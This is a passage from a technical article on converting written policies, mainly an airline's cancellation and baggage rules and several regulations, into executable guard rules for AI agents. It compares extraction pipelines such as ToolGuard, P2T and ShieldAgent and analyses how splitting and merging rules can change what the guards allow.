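They describe these results in words, without numbers, but the cancellation clause supports them. In the newer wording, one of the four alternatives is that the reservation is in business class. Without the line that introduces the list, that alternative has no connection to cancelling. In the 2024 wording, the "Otherwise" sentence taken alone would stop an uninsured economy customer from cancelling 18 hours after booking, even though the previous sentence allows it. Using the whole paragraph keeps the two sentences together.

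A paragraph may not contain everything the model needs to interpret a rule. The confirmation requirement, for example, is in a different part of the policy. Datla and colleagues found that the model recurrently gives a rule the wrong scope when the deciding words are elsewhere in the document or behind a cross-reference. The airline policy is short enough to send whole. With a long handbook, one compromise would be to send the general rules with every piece.

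### Filtering by signal words

P2T can also save money by shortening the text before the model reads it. In an optional step called clause mining, a conventional program looks for words of obligation and exception, such as "must" and "unless", and for named actors, amounts, deadlines and cross-references. It gives less weight to definitions and boilerplate.

Datla and colleagues warn that this can lose obligations that contain no signal words or that span several bullet points. The cancellation clause could be lost for either reason, because its alternatives are bullet points and a statement such as "the airline cancelled the flight" contains neither "must" nor "unless". The 2024 sentence that lets business passengers cancel unconditionally uses "can".

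Regulations also contain plain commands such as "demonstrate acceptable performance", which a search for "must" or "should" would miss. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) includes these commands among the roughly 676,000 provisions it extracted from US federal rules with GPT-5-mini. Adapting the word list to an organisation's style helps, as Datla and colleagues suggest, but if the filter removes a passage, a second look at the filtered text can't recover it. Since *DOCKET* used a model to extract provisions from almost 40,000 proposed and final rules, the saving from filtering a single handbook hardly seems worth the risk of losing rules.

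### Asking what is missing

ToolGuard's "add" stage, which the released package runs three times by default, asks the model which policies the first list missed.

The wording of the question needs care, because a model told that something is missing may invent it. The model has read many airline policies in training and can easily supply a plausible rule that this airline never wrote. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that general knowledge covers some kinds of rules much better than others. Its system writes content-moderation policies from web searches, and in each round it checks an index of its rules so far to decide what to search for next. When a model used the finished policy to judge advertisements, the section on exploitative advertisements worked almost as well as one written by experts (F1 of 0.908 against 0.920). The section on financial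 claims did much worse (0.597 against 0.833), because those rules depend on the company's own standards.

Rule extraction mostly targets such company-specific rules. The prompt should therefore allow the answer "nothing is missing" and require an exact quotation for every addition. The index is still worth adopting because gaps are easier to see in a list sorted by topic than in a flat one.

*Beyond Similarity* uses a program for part of the search. For each passage found in the first phase, the program checks whether a finished rule cites text that overlaps at least half of it. Passages without such a rule go back to the model for another attempt. On Wikipedia's neutrality policy, this check gave coverage above 0.94. That figure doesn't account for passages the first phase missed, because the program checks only the passages the model listed.

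A stricter version would take each paragraph that no rule cites and ask the model whether that paragraph contains a rule. The right answer would be no for the airline's promise of refunds within 5 to 7 business days. Zwerdling and colleagues similarly show human reviewers the text that no rule covers.

Running the first pass several times also helps, depending on how the developer combines the results. Yu and colleagues run theirs five times and keep a candidate only if most runs produce it. This removes flukes, but it can also remove real rules that are hard to spot. Suppose the model notices a certain passage in 40% of runs. Then

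$$P(\text{at least one of five runs finds it}) = 1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

$$P(\text{at least three of five runs find it}) \approx 32\%$$

The vote removed only three of the 79 airline candidates. Still, a developer looking for missed rules should keep whatever any run finds and let the later stages remove the mistakes.

### How much the models find

Zwerdling and colleagues wrote an answer key by hand to measure ToolGuard's extraction. One of them listed the passages that apply to each of the 14 airline tools, and two others reviewed and refined the list. They then compared the key with the passages that ToolGuard cited when it ran on five models from 2024 and early 2025. The F1 score is

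$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and is high only if both parts are high.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

(The F1 scores are a little lower than the formula gives for each row, presumably because they are averages over the tools.)

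Precision hardly varies, while recall ranges from 0.55 to 0.83, so the models differ mainly in how many rules they miss. Yu and colleagues cite a similar imbalance in AgentSpec, a system that enforces rules on agents. Its model-written rules for agents that act in a physical environment had a precision of about 96% and a recall of 71%.

Suppose a policy contains 100 relevant passages. At GPT-4o's rates, the model finds 77, misses 23 and adds about 10 wrong ones. A reviewer can remove the wrong ones by checking the roughly 87 citations. But finding the 23 missing ones means rereading the whole document with each tool in mind, because the list doesn't show where to look. ToolGuard's automatic tests don't help find them either, because the model writes tests only for the rules it has extracted. Once the guard is running, customer complaints about refusals may reveal a wrong rule, but a missing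 rule lets the forbidden call through.

GPT-4.1-mini has the same F1 as GPT-4o, but at its precision and recall it would find 83 passages, miss 17 and add about 18 wrong ones. That is the better result for a company that plans to have a person review the list. F1 doesn't show the difference because it gives missed and wrong passages equal weight.

These scores cover only whether the model cited the right passages. It can cite the right sentence and still write the wrong rule.

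#### Irrelevant text

The airline policy is short and nearly all of it matters, which is rarely true of company documents. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore added irrelevant material and ran GPT-4o again. In one test they added retail policies from another benchmark, and in the other they added airline policies they had written to be irrelevant to the tools.

| Added material | F1 with it after the real policy | F1 with it before the real policy |
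|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Retail policies | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Irrelevant airline policies | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Adding even the retail policies, which have nothing to do with flights, lowered GPT-4o's score by 15 points. It did better when the real policy came last, which fits earlier findings that GPT models favour the most recent text. Irrelevant sections may affect newer models less, but removing them before extraction takes little effort. If they have to stay, the important text is better placed at the end.

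#### Laws and standards

Datla and colleagues measured P2T's coverage of the annotators' passages on all four of their governance documents:

| Document | Passages in the answer key | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 20 | 0.55 ± 0.20 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US guidance) | 33 | 0.71 ± 0.13 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 71 | 0.75 ± 0.08 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health privacy) | 43 | 0.76 ± 0.11 |

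The AI Act looks hardest, but with only 20 passages its margin of error reaches 0.75, so it may not differ much from the others.

All four figures may be too high, because the annotators worked from clauses that the pipeline had already selected. If the pipeline skipped an obligation when selecting clauses, the answer key lacks it too, so it doesn't count as missed. However, the first drafts in Datla and colleagues' comparison of models had higher coverage, so the full pipeline may discard some rules after finding them.

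#### Results from 2026

Recent figures for the airline policy are better. In *EDGEGEN*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from an agent's policy to generate difficult test cases. They compared the extracted rules with lists they had written by hand. Their experiments used GPT-4.1, from 2025, and the newer GPT-5.4.

| Policy | Rules listed by hand | Rules extracted | Precision | Recall |
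|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 32 | 40 | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Retail | 21 | 24 | 100% | 95.2% |
| ToolSandbox (managing a device) | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The airline recall of 87.5% means four of the 32 rules were missing. This figure is hard to compare with GPT-4o's 77%, because Abichandani and colleagues counted rules for the policy as a whole, while Zwerdling and colleagues counted passages for each tool. Counting for the whole policy is easier, which may explain some of the improvement. Recall also fell as the number of rules rose, and a real handbook can contain far more than 32.

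One of the wrong airline rules limits a customer's baggage to the free allowance for her membership level and cabin. The policy sets that allowance but also lets customers bring extra bags for 50 dollars each. The extracted rule lacks this exception, so a guard built from it would turn away a customer willing to pay.

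## Splitting compound rules without changing their meaning

Many of the candidate rules a model finds are compound. One sentence of the airline policy, for example, limits a reservation to one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards. The next stage breaks such rules into atomic ones. The payment sentence is easy to split because each limit applies independently. The four conditions in the cancellation clause are alternatives, so a pipeline that turns each one into its own guard will refuse nearly every cancellation the policy allows.

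### Why pipelines split rules

ToolGuard splits rules mainly to simplify the code. Zwerdling and colleagues turn each atomic rule into its own Python function, and each tool's guard calls all the functions that concern that tool. The model writes and tests each function separately, so it never has to reason about the whole policy at once, which they say especially helps weaker models.

Small rules are also easier to review, because a one-condition rule is quick to compare with its source sentence. When a small rule blocks a call, the agent gets a specific reason.

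*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) splits compound clauses so that a program can work out which action is missing. The system checks a car's voice assistant, and each atomic rule has "one condition, one remedy". One rule requires the assistant, when it turns on the air conditioning, to close any window that is more than 20% open. If the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's 100%, and the rear windows 0% and 10%, the program requires two commands, one for each front window. The windows can be treated separately because each one that is more than 20% open must be closed, whatever the state of the others.

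### Which splits keep the meaning

An agent's tool call normally has to pass every guard. A split is therefore valid if the smaller rules, all enforced together, allow exactly the same actions as the original rule. Whether they do depends on the form of the rule. In this table, C is an action, and A and B are conditions:

| Form | Example from the airline policy | Safe to split? |
|---|---|---|
| If A or B, then not C | If a flight is delayed or already in the air, the agent cannot book it. | Yes |
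| C only if A and B | The agent may book only if the payment uses at most one travel certificate and at most one credit card. | Yes |
| C only if A or B | The agent may cancel only if the booking is less than a day old or the airline cancelled the flight (or one of the other alternatives holds). | No |
| If A and B, then not C | If a customer is a regular member, has no insurance and flies economy, the agent must not offer compensation. | No |

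Logicians write "if … then" as →, "and" as ∧, "or" as ∨ and "not" as ¬. The sign ≡ means that two formulas are true in exactly the same situations. For the booking example,

$$(A \lor B) \to \lnot C \;\equiv\; (A \to \lnot C) \land (B \to \lnot C)$$

Either condition is enough to forbid the booking, so one rule about delayed flights and another about flights in the air block the same bookings as the original sentence. For the payment example,

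$$C \to (A \land B) \;\equiv\; (C \to A) \land (C \to B)$$

Both limits are necessary, so the guard can check them one at a time. The same operation fails for the cancellation example:

$$C \to (A \lor B) \;\not\equiv\; (C \to A) \land (C \to B)$$

The original asks for at least one of the conditions, while the two separate rules together demand both. The split has turned an "or" into an "and". It also fails for the compensation example:

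$$(A \land B) \to \lnot C \;\not\equiv\; (A \to \lnot C) \land (B \to \lnot C)$$

Here the original rule forbids compensation only when all three conditions hold, but the separate rules forbid it when any one of them holds. Membership, insurance and cabin give eight combinations. The original rule forbids compensation in one of them, while the three separate rules forbid it in seven, leaving only insured silver or gold members in business class eligible.

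Chen and colleagues extracted a rule of the same form from the GitLab handbook. It forbids a user from deleting data if the data is confidential and the user lacks authorisation. Splitting it at "and" would stop authorised users from deleting confidential data and unauthorised users from deleting any data.

A single test covers all four forms. Once a rule is written as "C only if …", it can be split at its outermost joining word if that word is "and", but not if it is "or". For example, "If A or B, then not C" becomes "C only if not A and not B", which can be split. "If A and B, then not C" becomes "C only if not A or not B", which cannot. An instruction to split at "or" is therefore unreliable, because it works for prohibitions but fails for lists of permitted cases.

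### The cancellation clause in 32 cases

Leaving aside confirmation and flights already flown, the right to cancel depends on five yes-or-no facts:

- **24h**: the customer booked within the last 24 hours.
- **airline**: the airline cancelled the flight.
- **business**: the reservation is in business class.
- **insured**: the customer has travel insurance.
- **covered**: the reason for cancelling is one that the insurance covers, such as illness. This can be true even of a customer who never bought the insurance.

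Five such facts give 2⁵ = 32 possible situations. The policy permits cancellation when

$$\text{24h} \lor \text{airline} \lor \text{business} \lor (\text{insured} \land \text{covered})$$

The policy refuses only when the first three facts are false and the last two are not both true. This happens in three of the 32 possible situations, so it permits the other 29.

If the pipeline turns the alternatives into four guards, such as "cancel only if the customer booked within 24 hours" and "cancel only if the airline cancelled the flight", a call has to pass all four, so all five facts must be true. A customer can then cancel only if they booked business class within the last 24 hours, the airline has since cancelled the flight, and their insurance covers the reason. The guards permit this one situation and wrongly refuse the other 28 that the policy allows.

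The 32 situations are not equally common, so the share of eligible customers refused could differ from 28 out of 29. But most people who qualify probably do so on only one or two grounds, and these guards would refuse them all. If the customer with the two bags had booked business class, the policy would let her cancel her eight-day-old reservation, but three of the four guards would block the call. The agent might then tell her that she had booked too long ago, which doesn't matter in business class.

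Testing each guard separately would not reveal the error, which appears only when all the guards run on the same case. On its own, the 24-hour guard correctly accepts a booking made 18 hours ago and rejects one made 36 hours ago.

#### A split that works

The clause does contain one "and", inside the insurance condition, and a valid split can use it. The general equivalence is

$$x \lor (y \land z) \;\equiv\; (x \lor y) \land (x \lor z)$$

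If *x* stands for the first three alternatives together, the clause becomes two rules that must both hold:

$$(\text{24h} \lor \text{airline} \lor \text{business} \lor \text{insured}) \;\land\; (\text{24h} \lor \text{airline} \lor \text{business} \lor \text{covered})$$

The following customers all booked more than 24 hours ago, and the airline is still operating their flights:

| Customer | Rule ending in "insured" | Rule ending in "covered" | Result |
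|---|---|---|---|
| Business class, no insurance, change of plans | Pass | Pass | Allowed |
| Economy, insured, ill | Pass | Pass | Allowed |
| Economy, insured, change of plans | Pass | Block | Refused |
| Economy, no insurance, ill | Block | Pass | Refused |

This split permits the same 29 situations as the policy but loses most of the benefits of splitting. Neither rule matches a sentence in the policy, and both are nearly as long as the original. The rule ending in "covered" looks like a mistake, because by itself it would let an uninsured customer cancel because of illness. If a reviewer deleted it, insured customers could cancel for any reason.

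The number of rules can also grow quickly. If each of the four alternatives consisted of two conditions joined by "and", the same method would produce 2⁴ = 16 rules with four conditions each. It is usually better to leave the alternatives together.

The customer's confirmation, by contrast, belongs in a separate rule. Cancellation requires both eligibility and confirmation, so the guard can check the two independently, and the same confirmation rule can apply to every tool that changes a booking. Bouchekir and colleagues also check confirmation separately. Their program searches the conversation for a "yes" from the user to a question about the action, and blocks the call if there is none. Cancellation also requires that the customer has not flown any part of the trip, so the finished set has three rules: eligibility, confirmation and no flights flown.

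### What ToolGuard does with alternatives

ToolGuard splits rules at "or" and lets a call proceed only if every function for the tool returns success. These two choices could together produce the 28 false refusals. The released package combines its rules in the same way. According to *AI Agents Policy Adherence*, each rule declares a precondition that must hold before the tool runs, and a violation raises an error. Zwerdling and colleagues do not distinguish an "or" in a prohibition from an "or" between permitted cases when they describe the splitting step.

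Their printed results do not contain the mistake, however. In their numbered list of atomic policies from the 2024 wording, the first still joins the 24-hour window and cancellation by the airline with "or". Their record for the clause keeps the whole passage in one rule, and its examples of compliance include a recent booking and an insured one. A guard that required both a recent booking and insurance would probably fail on one of these examples, so attaching examples of different alternatives to the same rule helps catch an "or" that has become an "and". In their evaluation, the generated guards failed more often on allowed cases than on forbidden ones, but Zwerdling and colleagues attribute this to hallucinated code that kept the guards from finishing.

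The danger therefore comes from how a model might follow the instruction. Adding this sentence to the prompt should reduce it: "If the policy lists several cases in which an action is allowed, keep them in one rule."

ShieldAgent combines its rules less strictly. It learns a weight for each rule from examples, because Chen and colleagues expect some rules to be inaccurate and think that treating them all as absolute would flag too many safe actions. Training might reduce the weights of four badly split cancellation rules. But lower weights would also make it easier for an ineligible customer to cancel, so fixing the split is better.

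### Three ways to keep the alternatives

The simplest remedy is to put all the alternatives in one rule, which takes a single line of code:

```
eligible = within_24h or airline_cancelled or business or (insured and covered)
```

The reviewer has to read a slightly longer rule, and the tests need at least one example for each alternative, but this is little extra work for a clause of this size.

#### Rules that permit

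Another remedy is to write separate rules that grant permission, any one of which is enough. Everything else stays forbidden by default, and prohibitions override permissions. Cedar, the language that Mondl and colleagues used for their medical-records policy, works this way. In plain words, the cancellation rules would be:

- **Permit** if the customer booked within the last 24 hours.
- **Permit** if the airline cancelled the flight.
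- **Permit** if the reservation is in business class.
- **Permit** if the customer has insurance and it covers the reason.
- **Forbid** if the customer has not confirmed.
- **Forbid** if the customer has flown any part of the trip.

These rules are short and follow the policy's wording closely. Splitting permissions at "or" is safe, but splitting them at "and" is not. If the insurance rule became "permit if the customer has insurance" and "permit if the reason is covered", the rules would allow 31 of the 32 situations, two of them wrongly. The correct way to split a rule therefore depends on whether it is a permission or a requirement, and a field for this in each record would help the model.

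A reviewer with little time should look for missing prohibitions first, because a missed prohibition lets forbidden calls through, while a missed permission causes only false refusals.

#### A separate combining formula

*Think Before You Act* (2026) separates individual facts from the logic that joins them. Its system, JevAct, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to turn the airline policy into 86 yes-or-no questions about the six tools that change data. Before each call to one of these tools, a smaller model gives the probability of a "yes" to each question about that tool.

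Each question is labelled with the answer that indicates a violation. One cancellation question asks whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, with "no" marked as a violation. On its own, this question repeats the invalid split, because it would flag the cancellation of an older business-class booking as a violation. The paper observes that a list of independent questions "cannot express" the policy's alternatives. In a second request, Opus 4.6 therefore writes one formula per tool, combining the questions with "and", "or" and "not". The prompt tells it to join alternative conditions with "or" and leave out unnecessary questions.

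The resulting formula for cancellation is correct in outline, but it contains no "or". The list of questions had one for each of the four conditions, plus a summary question that asks whether at least one of them holds. The formula leaves out the four single questions and joins the summary question by "and" to seven others, such as whether the customer confirmed. The smaller model therefore has to judge all four conditions in one answer. If that answer is wrong, a developer cannot easily tell which condition the model misjudged.

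Using the four single questions would have caused a different problem. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less, so one doubtful answer among the four would make the whole "or" true. A filter also drops any question that signals a violation on more than 10% of the logged calls for its tool, and the formula then counts the dropped question as "yes". The 24-hour question could easily exceed that limit, since many legitimate cancellations come later, and its automatic "yes" would make every customer eligible. Counting it as "no" would instead refuse customers who qualify only through the 24-hour window. If a pipeline drops one of several alternatives, somebody needs to recheck the whole clause.

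JevAct also generates ordinary code to check anything that can be verified from the airline's records, such as the age of a booking. The prompt for this code includes a sample error message that lists all the failed alternatives together: the booking is too old, the cabin is not business, there is no insurance, and the airline did not cancel. The agent learns much more from this message than it would from "not within 24 hours".

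The experiments do not show how much the combining formula helps, because they test it together with other parts of the system. With JevAct, the number of airline tasks solved at least once in three attempts rose for four of six agents, fell for one and stayed the same for one. In a single-run comparison with GPT-4.1 as the agent, success was 50% without checks, 57.1% with the questions alone and 68% with the code alone. The airline's records contain most of the facts in the cancellation clause, so it seems better to handle the clause's "or" in code.

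### "Unless", "otherwise" and exceptions

"Unless" introduces a condition that lifts a prohibition. "The agent must not cancel unless the airline cancelled the flight" means the same as "the agent may cancel only if the airline cancelled the flight". If several exceptions follow "unless", they are alternatives and have to stay in the same rule. Splitting them into separate prohibitions with one exception each would allow the action only when every exception applies.

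"Otherwise" refers back to an earlier condition, so the model should write that condition out before splitting anything. In the 2024 airline wording, "otherwise" means that the customer did not book within 24 hours and the airline did not cancel the flight. The sentence then requires insurance for every cabin except business:

$$(C \land \lnot\text{24h} \land \lnot\text{airline} \land \lnot\text{business}) \to (\text{insured} \land \text{covered})$$

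A condition can move from the "if" side to the "then" side if it changes from "not *x*" to "*x*" and joins the rest by "or". Moving three conditions in this way gives

$$C \to \big(\text{24h} \lor \text{airline} \lor \text{business} \lor (\text{insured} \land \text{covered})\big)$$

This is the same rule as in the newer wording, so the two versions agree. It also shows that the "otherwise" sentence, written out in full, contains the whole eligibility rule. The sentence before it only grants permission, so it adds nothing for the guard to check.

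Careless splitting can change the meaning of the 2024 wording. If splitting drops the word "otherwise" from the rule, economy passengers always need insurance, and the guard permits 20 of the 32 situations instead of 29. If the pipeline also turns the permission in the preceding sentence into a requirement, the guard permits only 15.

Exceptions often appear in another sentence or section, and a model may extract them as separate rules. In a system where every guard must pass, a separate exception has no effect. For example, the baggage rule from Abichandani and colleagues' system omits the option to pay for extra bags. Adding the rule "customers may pay 50 dollars for an extra bag" would not help, because a permission cannot stop another guard from blocking the call. The exception has to be part of the limit, so that each bag must be either within the free allowance or paid for by the customer.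 In Cedar, too, a separate permission cannot override a prohibition, but a prohibition can have its own "unless" clause.

### Rules written backwards

A rule can also change its meaning if the model confuses "if" with "only if". The prompt that Chen and colleagues use to translate policies into logic contains an example of this. It says that the sentence "only authorized users can access personal data" should become

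$$(\text{authorised} \land \text{legitimate need}) \to \text{access}$$

The arrow points the wrong way. The sentence makes authorisation necessary for access, so the formula should be

$$\text{access} \to \text{authorised}$$

Under the prompt's version, an unauthorised user who reads personal data breaks no rule, because the "if" part is false. A user breaks the rule only by being authorised, having a legitimate need and *not* reading the data. The example also adds a legitimate-need condition that isn't in the sentence.

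Reversing the arrow also changes which splits are valid. If access requires authorisation and a legitimate need, the guard can check the two separately. But splitting the reversed formula at "and" would produce one rule requiring everyone with authorisation to access the data and another requiring everyone with a legitimate need to do so. The same prompt tells the model to break rules with several predicates into atomic ones whenever possible, so it could lead to this second error too.

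The implications run in the correct direction in the rules that Chen and colleagues print as results. In the GitLab rule, for instance, confidential data and a lack of authorisation together imply no deletion. GPT-4o evidently did not copy the faulty pattern in the prompt's example every time, but anyone who reuses the prompt should correct the example first. A simple check is to ask the model for a situation that would break each rule. If it describes an authorised employee who leaves a file unread, the rule is backwards.

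### Splitting too finely

Even valid splits have a drawback. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) looks for conflicts among 405 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. The paper normally treats a sentence as one rule, even if it lists several actions or conditions. It splits a sentence only if the sentence contains policies that can stand alone, for example when one part requires something and another forbids something.

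Only 26 sentences in the inventory contain more than one rule, and OpenAI's markings had already divided 23 of them. After the first pass, Xie and colleagues went through every section again, looking for sentences they had split too much and rules they had missed.

The size of the inventory matters because conflicts arise between rules, and 405 rules make 81,810 possible pairs. Splitting each rule in two would make 327,645 pairs, about four times as many, and most of the new ones would be useless to compare. Finer splitting also tends to produce more duplicates for the next stage to merge.

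Xie and colleagues keep a qualification with its rule if it narrows the rule, but make it a separate rule if it permits otherwise restricted behaviour. This works for them because they keep the rules in ordinary language and give the relevant exceptions and examples as context to the model that checks whether two rules conflict. A guard that runs each rule as separate code has no such context, so a pipeline for guards should keep both kinds of qualification with the rule they modify.

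Zwerdling and colleagues also see value in larger groups. Keeping related material together, such as the rules on payment methods, makes an expert's review easier and helps the model write the code. They measured how closely each model's groups matched those of human annotators, using a version of the Rand index that allows one passage to belong to several groups. The index measures how often the model and the annotators agree on whether two passages belong together.

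GPT-4o had a grouping score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Llama-3.3-70B had 0.81. GPT-4.1-mini found the largest share of the relevant passages but had the lowest grouping score, 0.66. A model that is good at finding rules may therefore be a poor choice for dividing them, and a pipeline can use different models for the two jobs. The grouping score doesn't measure whether a model preserves the policy's logic, so a model could group every passage correctly and still write "and" where the policy has "or".

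A model can get much of the benefit of splitting a rule by keeping the rule whole and splitting its predicates. ShieldAgent's refinement prompt tells the model to write predicates that each describe a single fact. For example, "the insurance applies" can become "the customer has insurance" and "the insurance covers the reason", and the rule keeps its meaning as long as "and" joins them. A database lookup can show whether the customer has insurance, while the reason may have to come from the conversation. A developer can write and test a small function for each fact, then combine the functions in the one-line eligibility rule, where a reviewer can see every "and" and "or" at once.

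## Merging duplicates and finding conflicts

By this stage the list usually contains duplicate rules, either because the policy repeats itself or because of overlapping pieces of text, repeated passes, tool-by-tool extraction and splitting. Chen and colleagues note that refinement may also introduce repetitive or even contradictory rules, because their model refines rules one at a time, without a view of the whole set.

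An exact duplicate does not change what a guard allows, because a call that passes a check once will pass it again. But it wastes a reviewer's time, and if the airline changes its policy and somebody updates only one copy, the old copy keeps blocking calls. Near-duplicates cause trouble even before the policy changes. If one rule requires a booking to be "at most 24 hours old" and another requires "less than 24 hours", the stricter rule blocks a booking that is exactly 24 hours old.

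Duplicates also make the rules harder for a model to use. *Beyond Similarity*, which gives a model only the rules that apply to its task, tested leaving out the merging phase. On Wikipedia's neutrality policy, the set grew from 119 rules to 127, and the model repaired 65.4% of biased sentences instead of 68.2%, a difference of three sentences out of 107. The effect was larger on the labour agreement of the NBA, the American basketball league. That agreement repeats similar provisions for several exceptions to the salary cap. Without merging, the set grew from 195 rules to 230, and accuracy on questions about player transactions fell from 35.9% to 31.3%. But parallel provisions can differ in their amounts or conditions, so a careless merge is also most likely to damage them.

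### From identical fields to a model's judgement

The method that needs the least computation compares the rules' fields. In P2T, Datla and colleagues compute a signature for each rule from its scope, hazard, conditions, exceptions, requirements and severity. Rules with the same signature become one rule, which is supposed to collect all their source passages. This is quick and produces few wrong merges, but it misses a duplicate if a single word differs.

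P2T next compares the embeddings of rules within each block, such as rules from the same document with the same scope, and merges pairs with high similarity. Blocks greatly reduce the number of comparisons, since even 119 rules form 7,021 pairs. They also prevent some bad merges, such as combining a duty of doctors with a similar duty of insurers.

Two rules can have high similarity but different meanings. "The agent may cancel if the customer has insurance" and "the agent may cancel if the customer has insurance that covers the reason" differ by only four words, but a merge that keeps the shorter sentence restores the overgenerous rule that the critic was supposed to catch.

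A model can judge such pairs better, at the price of more calls. *Beyond Similarity* gives each rule one to three tags and sends a pair to the model only if the rules share a tag. The paper describes four verdicts:

| Verdict | What the system does | Example from the airline policy |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Merges the rules | Two passes extract the confirmation requirement for cancellations in different words. |
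| Overlap | Links them and keeps both | The agent may cancel business-class reservations, and may cancel bookings less than a day old. A new business-class booking falls under both. |
| Conflict | Flags the pair | One rule forbids bags beyond the free allowance, and another lets customers pay for extra bags. |
| Independent | Leaves them alone | One rule limits gift cards, and another concerns flights already flown. |

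The prompt printed in the paper has a fifth verdict, "subsumption", for a rule that is a special case of another. For example, requiring confirmation before cancelling is a special case of requiring confirmation before any change to the booking database. The prompt permits keeping both rules if the narrower one adds useful information. The cancellation rule does, because the general rule's list of examples omits cancelling.

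The prompt defines duplicates as rules whose condition and action are both effectively the same, which is a sensible standard. The weak point is the tags, which a model assigns earlier. If it tags one of two baggage rules "luggage" and the other "payment", the two are never compared.

### Merging predicates first

In the pruning half of its refine-and-prune cycle, ShieldAgent merges predicates first and then rewrites every rule that uses them. This makes duplicate rules easier to find. For example, if one rule requires `recent_booking` and another requires `booked_within_24h`, giving both predicates the same name may make the rules identical, in which case a plain text comparison can find the duplicate.

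For a merge, the prompt requires a meaningful new predicate that represents the "combined intent" of the old ones, and new rules that "perfectly preserve the logic and intent of all original rules". These are the right requirements, but the published algorithm never compares the new rules with the old ones. It only repeats the verifiability check on the altered rules.

In one of the paper's examples, the record for GitLab's rule on confidential data defines a predicate called `user_authorized`, but the formula below it uses `is_authorized_user`. These clearly mean the same thing, and a program would need them merged before it could run the rule. A similar name, `is_user_authorized`, appears elsewhere in the paper in a rule against deleting data without the user's consent, whereas the GitLab rule checks whether the user has permission to delete the data. An employee can have permission without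 having consented to a particular deletion, so merging all three names would remove one of the two checks. Chen and colleagues' refinement prompt instructs the model to rename a predicate that has different meanings in different rules, but this works only if the model detects the difference.

"Combined intent" is a risky phrase for the same reason. "The customer has insurance" and "the insurance covers the reason" are about the same subject, but merging them into one predicate is safe only if the predicate's definition requires both facts.

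### A merge that lost a duty

Datla and colleagues illustrate P2T's merging with Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act. This provision allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, in order to detect and correct bias, if they met six conditions. P2T extracted two rules from conditions (a) and (f):

- Providers must verify and document that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice for detecting bias.
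- Providers must ensure that their records of processing activities explain why the sensitive data were necessary and why alternatives would not work.

The embedding step merged the two rules, and Datla and colleagues present this as a success because both "express one obligation". But a provider can comply with either rule and break the other. One provider might test synthetic data thoroughly and put the results in an engineering report, but leave the explanation out of its records of processing activities, a specific document required by EU data protection law. A merged rule about verification would miss that breach. If the merged rule were about records instead, it would miss a provider that wrote a confident explanation in them without having tested anything.

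The mistake probably began during extraction. Condition (a) requires that other data cannot do the job and contains nothing about documentation. The model added "and document", which made the extracted rule look much more like condition (f) than the original condition does.

The law has since changed, which is another reason to keep track of sources. The consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 10* page no longer contains paragraph 5. Its conditions are now in Article 4a, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu as *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, and (a) and (f) are still separate items in a list that providers must satisfy in full. A company updating its rules has to find every rule that came from the old paragraph, which it can do only if each merged rule still carries all its references.

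### What merging did to P2T's rules

Across its documents, P2T extracted 522 rules and kept 427 after merging, a reduction of 18%:

| Document | Extracted | After merging | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 63 | 51 | 19% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 122 | 117 | 4% |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 94 | 77 | 18% |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 196 | 140 | 29% |
| Total as published | 522 | 427 | 18% |

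The four documents add up to only 475 rules before merging and 385 after. The published totals evidently include a fifth document, since the paper's description of its answer key lists five rule counts. One of them is 42, which is exactly the difference between 385 and the published total after merging.

The counts do not show how many of the 95 removed rules were true duplicates. Datla and colleagues' comparison with human annotations gives some idea, because it includes a run with merging and a run without:

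| Model | Measure | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Coverage | 0.944 | 0.887 |
| | Span F1 | 0.978 | 0.964 |
| | Similarity of requirements | 0.563 | 0.501 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Coverage | 0.803 | 0.817 |
| | Span F1 | 0.882 | 0.876 |
| | Similarity of requirements | 0.269 | 0.276 |

With GPT-5-mini, merging lowered coverage by more than the judge-and-repair step had raised it. If the test set was the Microsoft standard with its 71 annotated passages, coverage fell from 67 passages to 63 with GPT-5-mini and rose by one passage with GPT-4o-mini. Merging cannot discover new passages, so the gain of one is probably noise, and the loss of four is not much larger. Datla and colleagues describe a trade-off between reducing redundancy and preserving recall.

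Coverage should not fall if a merged rule keeps its references, because one rule that cites two passages covers both. P2T's printed record format may explain the loss of coverage. It has room for only one citation and one passage identifier per rule, although the paper describes merging as keeping all contributing passages. Allowing a list of references would avoid this problem, and should be the first change for anyone who adopts the format.

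Wu and colleagues, whose system writes content-moderation policies from web searches, use a merging prompt that handles this better. The model must return each merged rule with exact copies of the original rules, so a reviewer can quickly see whether a condition has disappeared. Wu and colleagues also ask the model for several short sentences instead of one long one.

Wu and colleagues also compressed the finished policy into a shorter set of rules. They suspect that this removes rare qualifiers that matter in borderline cases, but their results only partly support that. The shorter policy did worse in three of four sections when a model judged each advertisement once, but better in two sections and worse in one when the majority of ten answers was used.

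### Finding conflicts with a solver

Suppose the list contains these two baggage rules, of which the first is the faulty one from Abichandani and colleagues' system:

1. If a bag exceeds the free allowance, the agent must not add it.
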